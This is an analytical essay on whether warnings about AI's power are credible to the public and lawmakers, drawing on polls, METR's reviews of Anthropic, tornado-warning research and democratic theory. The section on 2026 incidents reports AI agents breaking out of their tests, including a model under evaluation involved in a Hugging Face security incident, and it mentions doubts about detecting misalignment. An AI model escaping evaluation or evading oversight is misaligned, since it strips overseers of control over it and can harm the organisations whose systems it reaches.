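The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept its conclusions. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't know how many reviews went unpublished. But the published review was critical, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't suppressing bad news.

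METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low". By November, METR had much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for early warning.

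Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's wider assessment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator was competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

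### Experiments on risk messages

A common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three 2024 experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each participant read either nothing or five news items on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

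Reading items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read these items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. All groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

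So the strong form of the complaint looks wrong for individual readers, at least right after they have read a few headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect, and newspapers and parliaments have limited time even if readers' concern is not limited. The results also slightly support the cynics, because reading about AI's dangers made people think AI was more capable of causing them. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether it made anyone more likely to buy AI products or shares.

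People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mainly for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They found that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. People can worry about these issues without believing in extraordinary AI capabilities. The Harvard talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a weak test of persuasion, because the audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group.

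These studies vary what a warning says or compare people before and after hearing one. To measure directly how credible warnings are, researchers would have to have an AI executive, a former employee, an academic and a government tester deliver the same warning, then compare the effects. Older research suggests that the speaker's interests would matter. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), students read a statement from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for giving prosecutors less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued for giving them more. By analogy, an AI company might persuade people more by asking for a restriction that would hurt its own business than by describing a catastrophe. But readers could easily see what the criminal stood to lose, whereas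 a restriction on AI might benefit the company that proposes it in ways the public can't see.

### False alarms and tornadoes

Many people who worry about AI also worry about crying wolf. If the public hears that GPT-2 and Mythos are dangerous and nothing terrible happens, it may ignore the next warning. Some of the same people were involved in both. Amodei, for example, worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

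Trusting a speaker less after a false alarm can be rational. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be like the company in the earlier example or like the independent tester. A first warning would raise the listener's estimate of danger from 10% to 21%. If that warning turns out to be false, the listener should think it 86% likely that the speaker is like the company, which gives false alarms six times as often as the tester. The next warning would then raise a 10% estimate to only 16%.

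Tornado warnings are a good practical test because roughly three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

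The two studies measured different things, since people who say in a survey that they take shelter may not do so. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested decisions under more controlled conditions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more. The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real, but smaller and less automatic than the fable suggests.

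It's hard to say how much of this applies to AI. People who live in a tornado zone hear many warnings and know within an hour or so whether each was right. Nobody can check warnings of an AI catastrophe that way. Even if the risk were 2% a year, there would be an 82% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence that there was no risk. Each warning may also concern a stronger model than the last, whereas tornadoes change little from year to year.

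With so little feedback, people may judge a warning by whatever outcome they can see. If a release passes without incident, for example, they may count the warning as false even if it was only early. Someone who gives baseless warnings, meanwhile, may never lose credibility because nobody can prove them wrong. The weather research does support stating probabilities. A warning of a 5% chance of disaster remains credible after a quiet year, unlike a warning that disaster is coming.

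### What an outsider can look for

People who can't use a model can still ask whether someone warning about it would say the same thing if it were safe. A claim that the model can complete a particular simulated attack is better than a claim that it is terrifying, because another tester can run the same test. The speaker also needs to have seen the relevant evidence, which many distinguished signatories of warnings haven't, and to have little to gain from alarm, which rules out many executives. Few people meet both conditions. An outside evaluator with real access comes closest, as long as the company can't choose which findings are published.

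People are also more likely to believe a warning from someone who sometimes reports good news. METR doesn't always sound the alarm: it called Mythos 5 roughly on-trend and agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. So its judgment that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold deserves more weight than the mention of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, even though the prospectus is far more alarming.

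## Whether public views of AI reach lawmakers

An outside evaluator can judge that a model is close to a dangerous threshold, but only a government can make the company stop. For public opinion to produce a law on AI, people have to want one, care about it more than about other issues, and vote or organise accordingly. Legislators then have to notice and act.

A perception gap could keep public views from influencing lawmakers. People who think AI is weak may tell a pollster they support rules and then forget about the issue, and legislators who share that view may ignore both voters who want rules and experts' warnings.

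### How closely policy follows opinion

Popular proposals often fail, whatever their subject. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at 1,779 possible changes to federal policy that surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each one within four years. Changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page also estimated that rich people and organised interest groups had substantial independent influence, while middle-income people had almost none.

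Critics doubt the finding about middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions, which makes it hard to tell whom the government was following. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. This criticism doesn't affect the 43% figure, so Congress could ignore 80% support for an AI rule even if every member thought AI was extremely powerful.

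Politicians also misread their constituents. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, 2018) used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state-level politicians estimated local opinion on nine issues. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were. One likely reason is that Republican voters contacted legislators more often. AI was not among the nine issues, but a legislator who hears about it mainly from company lobbyists and safety campaigners could easily misjudge what constituents want.

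Congressional staff seem to know that AI decides few votes. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November's midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts, found that 1% considered AI the most important issue for Congress.

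### What legislators and officials believe about AI

Some officials expect AI to advance very quickly. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80% by 2035. LEAP's median expert, asked in the same spring, expected it in 2050, but LEAP's definition was demanding and the two surveys may not have meant the same thing by the term. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%.

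More than 93% of these practitioners had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The results are good evidence that some people in government share the technical insiders' expectations, but they don't show how common such people are.

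*What Washington Says About AGI* covers every member of Congress, though less reliably. Its author used one AI model to search for each member's public statements and another to score how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence. The paper found that few members had made statements taking it seriously, and that those who had were not concentrated on the left or the right. The author warns that the method is noisy. Members may also hold beliefs they see no advantage in stating publicly.

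Some legislators have spoken about AI the way the most worried insiders do. At a hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But at another gathering, according to an article on Rep. Min's website, members raised concerns that don't depend on AI becoming much more capable, including federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, and AI's energy use.

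Surveys that predate today's AI agents found that many politicians felt poorly informed about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

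Politicians and their staff are using AI more. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Using a chatbot to read up on a policy probably gives them an office worker's view of AI rather than an engineer's.

Officials who specialise in AI therefore seem to hold views close to those of technical insiders, while the average legislator is probably closer to the public. The judgment about the average legislator is tentative because these surveys measured understanding, worry and use better than beliefs about what AI can do.

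### Support for rules and the priority people give them

Polls show strong public support for regulating AI, which is evidence against the idea that low estimates of AI's capability hold back policy by making people indifferent to rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86% of American adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

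People can support a rule in a poll without giving anything up, though. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development, but people might have answered differently if it had mentioned higher prices or Chinese competition. AI also ranks well below other issues when people decide how to vote. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures for AI from two October polls.

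| Who answered in 2026 | Question | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, October (AP-NORC) | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Registered voters, October (Gallup) | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (building data centres) | Iran, 47% |
| Likely voters in closely fought districts, May (Navigator) | Single most important issue for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |

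The share of people who say they care about AI depends heavily on whether a survey allows them to name several issues or only one. The 35% in October is a substantial minority, but elections depend more on people who would change their vote.

A rough calculation shows why the priority voters give AI matters more than how many of them support safety standards. Suppose 1% of a district's 300,000 voters choose a candidate solely on AI policy, and they divide over safety standards as Quinnipiac's respondents did. Among those 3,000 voters, a candidate who backs the standards would beat one who rejects them by 2,310 votes (2,580 to 270). If support rose to 95% and opposition fell to 5%, the lead would grow to 2,700. If support and opposition stayed the same but 3% of the district's voters chose solely on AI policy, the lead would be 6,930.

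Convincing people that AI is powerful would therefore help mainly if it made them care more about AI policy. That is plausible, since a technology seems more urgent if it could take someone's job. But people can find AI impressive and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. A pollster could test this by asking the same people how capable they think AI is and how much it affects their vote. Until then, the most defensible version of the claim that public doubt slows policy depends on a guess that people who think AI is more capable will care more about AI policy.

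The Axios-CivicScience index can't fill this gap because none of its six parts measures what people think AI can do. They cover views on AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth, and support for AI development and new data centres. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the index's first result, a score of 41.8 out of 100 from more than 7,300 adults in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on economic growth, while negative answers led by 30.4 points on job creation, and people who expect AI to speed up growth without creating jobs don't think it is weak.

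The perception gap may have more influence on which rules people want. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and a similar share wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A data centre is easier to oppose than an unreleased model, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents didn't want one in their community. Legislators who follow these preferences could pass many AI laws without addressing the most worried insiders' fears.

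The surveys of local officials best support the idea that seeing what AI can do changes policy views. Hatz and colleagues found that officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But the officials could also have been responding to a year of news coverage and warnings, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. They also found that officials had become more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, so fear may have increased support for regulation as much as admiration did.

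### Parties, lobbyists and China

Neither American party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Voters in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll of registered voters found Democrats ahead on the issue, 42% to 29% (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). Labow's survey of all adults, at about the same time, found Democrats ahead by only 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so many of its respondents may have named a party without having a firm view.

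Other polls also suggest that AI is only weakly partisan. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any issue. Legislators have little to gain from leading on such an issue, but they can also find allies in the other party more easily. Weak partisanship can therefore explain slow progress better than it can explain an outright refusal to act.

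Lobbying better explains why officials refuse to regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that may have been his real reason despite the companies' opposition. Lobbying also fails sometimes, as in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws even though parts of the industry had supported the ban.

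The perception gap can also help lobbyists, because a legislator who thinks AI is overhyped will be easier to persuade that a safety rule is unnecessary. But if a legislator thinks AI is powerful, a lobbyist can warn that China will get it first.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 shows where that argument can lead. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a June memorandum, the president told the department to get frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. People would not accept such risks for a technology they considered weak. Yet the national security practitioners, who also expect AI to become extremely capable, preferred to give up some speed for safety. Raising legislators' estimates of AI's capability could therefore push policy in either direction, depending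 on whether they fear losing control of AI more than losing a race.

### What moved officials in 2026

Officials reacted quickly when AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that a model under evaluation had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents of their own over the next two weeks. By 3 August, two members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September legislators in both parties were floating proposals because they were concerned that developers could lose control of their models.

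A change in public opinion probably doesn't explain why officials acted. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. That question wasn't about losing control of AI, so worry about agents may have grown without affecting the result. But officials acted within days of the disclosures, before most constituents could have organised, and campaign groups were already asking the White House and Congress for an investigation.

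The incidents gave legislators something specific to ask about, which a general warning rarely does. Legislators could also respond easily, because asking for a briefing or telling a company to keep its records doesn't require a majority vote. These reactions are therefore better evidence that legislators are paying attention than that they are willing to restrict AI.

A contract dispute prompted another set of bills. Early in 2026, negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the use of the company's AI for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Within a few months, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill to write restrictions like Anthropic's into federal law, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced one on human authority over autonomous weapons.

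In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved something much narrower, a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Almost everyone in the field already accepted the narrow rule, and 96% of the practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Legislators could agree on it without settling how capable AI was, because people who think AI makes constant mistakes and those who think it could outwit its operators both have reason to keep it away from a launch decision.

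In Britain, ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, briefs MPs directly and gives citizens tools for contacting them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs from three parties, that would make a minister report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to the same source, this is the first time Parliament has considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Campaigners can evidently get an idea before Parliament without first persuading the public, but they probably need the government's support to get it any further.

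Incidents, a dispute or direct lobbying prompted events in all three cases, and public opinion had at most a background role. It may still have affected how safe legislators felt speaking up, since a member of Congress who reads that 86% of people want safety standards has less to fear from proposing them.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments that want to regulate a new technology face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Regulating AI is harder still because the companies that a rule would restrict hold some of the best early evidence.

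Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and a rule to reduce that harm costs *C*. If the government acts now, the rule prevents a share *e* of the harm. If it waits for clear evidence, it pays for the rule only if the danger is real, but the late rule prevents a smaller share, *l*. Acting now has the lower expected cost when *C*(1 − *p*) < *p*(*e* − *l*)*H*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a harm of 100. An early rule would prevent 80% of the harm, while the same rule adopted later, only if the danger proved real, would prevent 30%. Acting early is then worthwhile if the rule costs less than about 5.6. For someone who puts the chance of harm at 1%, the limit is only about 0.5. Disagreement about AI can therefore lead people to disagree about when to act, even if they would support the same rule once the evidence was in.

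Better testing can reduce the disagreement without settling who is right about the danger. If an institute detects the problem soon enough for the late rule to prevent 70% of the harm, then at a 10% chance of danger the early rule is worth only about 1.1, and the government can wait in more cases. This assumes that the tests would detect the danger, and METR doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect misalignment.

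Britain has partly followed this approach. In a December 2025 answer, a minister wrote that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, a member of the Lords asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and another minister cited experts who thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Because AISI has access to unreleased models, ministers can check such expectations against tests. The American practitioners, by contrast, agreed that their government lacked enough independent capacity to test AI.

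Disclosure duties also help by giving companies less choice about what to reveal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the summer's three incident reports varied widely in detail and rigour, which led the researchers to ask what a standard form should look like. California passed SB 53 in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials can therefore learn about some dangers before a product launch. But the companies write the summaries, and officials without technical staff may struggle to judge them.

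Even good information helps little if nobody has decided how to act on it. The practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign that humans were losing control of an AI system, and 59% named speed of response among the main shortfalls in defending against AI threats. A legislature could address part of this problem in advance by specifying which test results would trigger a delay or further testing. Legislators who disagree about how soon AI will produce such results could still vote for the rule, because it would impose little burden if the doubters turned out to be right.

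## Whether safety rules can be justified to people who doubt AI's power

A safety rule that burdens no one unless AI proves dangerous is easy to defend to someone who thinks it won't, but many safety rules impose burdens from the first day. If a government holds back a model that could help to cure a disease, patients wait longer whether or not the model was dangerous. The government may base the delay on a test result that the company keeps confidential. Most citizens can't inspect that result, and few trust the company that supplies it.

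### Whom people trust

Anthropic measured that distrust in its first Public Record survey, published in June 2026. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, by 43%. Most respondents (71%) wanted the government to help regulate AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it.

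Anthropic sells AI and has proposed mandatory outside testing, so a finding that the public wants regulation supports its proposal. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate public distrust of AI companies, and Pew's February 2026 survey also found distrust. Gottfried and colleagues reported that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

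Much of that distrust depends on who is in power. Between the two Pew surveys, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. The share of Republicans without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. A regulator that seems to be under the president's control would probably lose one party's trust each time the presidency changed parties.

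Not everyone distrusts government. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland.

| Institution | Americans who trust it to make decisions about AI | Swiss respondents with high trust in it to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| AI or technology companies | 15% | 10% |
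| National government or authorities | 20% | 42% |
| International bodies | 20% | 27% |
| Independent experts (US), universities and research institutes (Switzerland) | 43% | 57% |

The questions differed, and only about a tenth of the people EPFL invited replied, so the exact differences between countries mean little. But experts ranked first and companies last in both columns. A government might therefore justify a rule by citing experts, if people could tell which experts to believe.

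### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He proposed looking at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. All five are harder to apply to AI capability than to most subjects.

A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. Secrecy makes this evidence unreliable for AI, because an insider can answer any sceptic by saying that unreleased models do better. The sceptic can't rebut that reply, and a listener can't tell whether it is a bluff. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that well-prepared debaters will seem more expert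 than real experts who argue badly.

Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Suppose one expert, *X*, believes a claim *H*, and a second expert, *Y*, agrees. Goldman shows that *Y*'s agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by a further P(*Y*|*X*, *H*) / P(*Y*|*X*, not *H*). If *Y* would agree with *X* 90% of the time whether *H* was true or false, the ratio is 1 and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence for *H*. If *Y* would agree 90% of the time when *H* is true but only 30% when it is false, the odds triple.

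The 91% of Anthropic's staff who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 aren't blind followers, since many of them work with the models themselves. But they see the same models, hear the same internal arguments and chose the same employer, so a thousand of their opinions count for far less than a thousand independent ones. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle and thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Levy raises the more practical difficulty that scientists have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from herding.

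A novice can use credentials to see that other experts have approved someone. But nobody licenses people to judge frontier models, and the winner of a famous prize in another subject may never have seen one. An endorsement from an evaluator such as METR is more relevant, but METR needs the companies' permission to see the companies' unpublished evidence.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Comparing interests helps a novice when only one side has something to gain. In many public arguments about AI, one person works for a company and the other campaigns against it, but both get more money and attention if people think AI is powerful. Their agreement that it is powerful may therefore reflect a shared bias, which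 Goldman thinks is especially hard for outsiders to detect. Sceptics with an audience to please have an incentive to play down AI's power.

Track records are the best of the five. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, which anyone there that day can check, even though only an astronomer could have predicted it. Predictions about AI become checkable in the same way. People can learn that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and that most forecasters had thought success on such a problem unlikely so soon, without understanding the hypothesis itself.

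A good forecasting record on one question may not carry over to another. Someone who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics could be wrong about office work, where forecasts have tended to be too high, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes. Secrecy also makes records hard to check, since a company can say after a launch that it expected the result. Companies and sceptics could both build a record by publishing dated predictions about a company's next model before training begins.

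Goldman ends with mixed feelings, and Levy is more pessimistic. He thinks people mainly use such tests to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so they will find more sources like those they started with, whether those were reliable sources or cranks. Levy would stop looking for a method that novices can apply alone and work on improving trust instead.

### What is wrong with deferring

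Even if people trusted the right experts, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would object to letting those experts decide for them. People must obey laws, and in a democracy they have an equal right to shape them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that whoever imposes a law must therefore try to convince them with reasons that address their actual views, even if those views are mistaken. On this account, "you haven't seen the models" is not an acceptable answer to a citizen who thinks a safety rule is pointless.

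In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont objects to blind deference, which she defines as deferring with no reason to expect the decision you would have made yourself if you had thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers blindly. Lafont doesn't expect citizens to become scientists, and a voter who knows nothing about a technical subject can avoid blind deference by choosing someone with similar values and priorities.

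A decision also isn't justified just because the person making it is probably right. Anthropic's staff know more about the model than a citizen does, but that doesn't entitle them to choose which risks are acceptable for her. She might weigh a faster cure for cancer against a small chance of catastrophe quite differently from them. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont makes the same point about the pandemic. Doctors and economists could describe the choices, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

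Her critics think she asks too much. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* points to the division of labour in modern societies, where citizens often know little about politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that no law could meet a requirement that everyone endorse it, if that meant anything like complete consensus. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* uses the example of climate engineering to argue that deferring to technical experts isn't blind, because people can give a good reason for it, namely that the experts know more.

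Lafont accepts delegation, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. She objects when the person who knows the facts also chooses the values. A legislature could respect that by deciding how much risk it will tolerate, then letting a technical body judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit. The body might report that a model completed a simulated attack on a power grid in three runs out of ten. Elected politicians should decide, in advance if possible, whether such a result justifies a six-month delay.

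Lafont thinks the power to dismiss the body would help but would not be enough. She points out that citizens who let a dictator make every decision aren't governing themselves just because they could revoke the arrangement later. The body would also have to explain its decisions in terms that people could compare with their own priorities.

Some evidence would still have to stay secret, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. Legislators from every party, including some who doubt that AI is dangerous, could inspect it privately. Doubters would then have reason to expect that someone with a similar outlook had checked it. That is much better than a company's assurance, and better than a report from officials whom one party distrusts.

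Most frontier safety rules directly bind AI companies, which already have the evidence, so the companies have little reason to complain that they are being asked to defer blindly. The rules affect the public indirectly, through delayed products or higher prices. That makes Lafont's objection somewhat less serious for a rule on testing than for a rule that controls what ordinary people may do with their own computers.

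### Safety as a cover for power

Some critics suspect that the whole purpose of safety arguments is to demand deference. As they see it, a few rich companies build systems that most people never asked for, announce that the systems are dangerous, then present themselves as the only ones competent to control them. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to give power, resources and decisions to "an engineering elite". *AI Risks* (2023) warns that business revenue and national security motivate some of the rival camps in the AI debate, and that lawmakers who miss this may misread those camps' policy demands.

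Some evidence supports the charge. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on safety grounds, some of the world's most powerful companies got a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't use. Rules can also favor large companies. If outside tests cost $20 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it to test one model, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half its money.

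The public's priorities also differ from those of the most worried insiders. In Anthropic's survey, people were more concerned about criminals and terrorists using AI, or about surveillance, than about AI "going rogue". Privacy and child safety were the only two of the eight areas covered where a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role. If a legislature spends most of its time on loss of control of AI, people who worry mainly about surveillance can fairly complain that its agenda reflects other people's priorities.

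The dangers may still be real. Epoch AI's review confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, which was a reason not to release it to everyone at once. Large companies also sometimes oppose safety rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with California's SB 1047. But they may still prefer a mild law to a strict one, so other safety rules could entrench them.

Majorities in every American state also want regulation, so support for it is not confined to an elite. The charge is therefore more useful for deciding how to write rules than whether to have any. California's SB 53 applies only to large developers, which reduces the burden on start-ups but means a small developer could release something dangerous without the same checks. A law could also stop companies from choosing their own testers and require the testers to publish their results.

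### What citizens decided after deliberating

One way to find out whether doubters can accept safety rules is to give ordinary people time, information and a chance to argue. A citizens' assembly is a small, varied group chosen to discuss a subject and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants usually answer a survey before and after a discussion, and organisers may compare them with a control group that didn't take part.

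EPFL ran its assembly over two weekends in November 2025. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and political views. Volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other respondents, but the lottery corrected for this, and 37.5% of the final group had a degree.

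The participants spent the first day learning about AI, then chose issues and wrote 20 proposals under the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". They called for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for workers changing careers, labels on work made by humans, and action against cybercrime. They warned that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and wanted limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

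The 40 participants recognised AI's "immense potential" and treated the subject as urgent, but they may have been cautious about AI before they deliberated. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were already very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted strict public oversight. EPFL's report doesn't compare the participants' opinions before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show whether they moved towards the insiders' view. They also deliberated without using AI, so the discussions gave them no practice with a strong agent.

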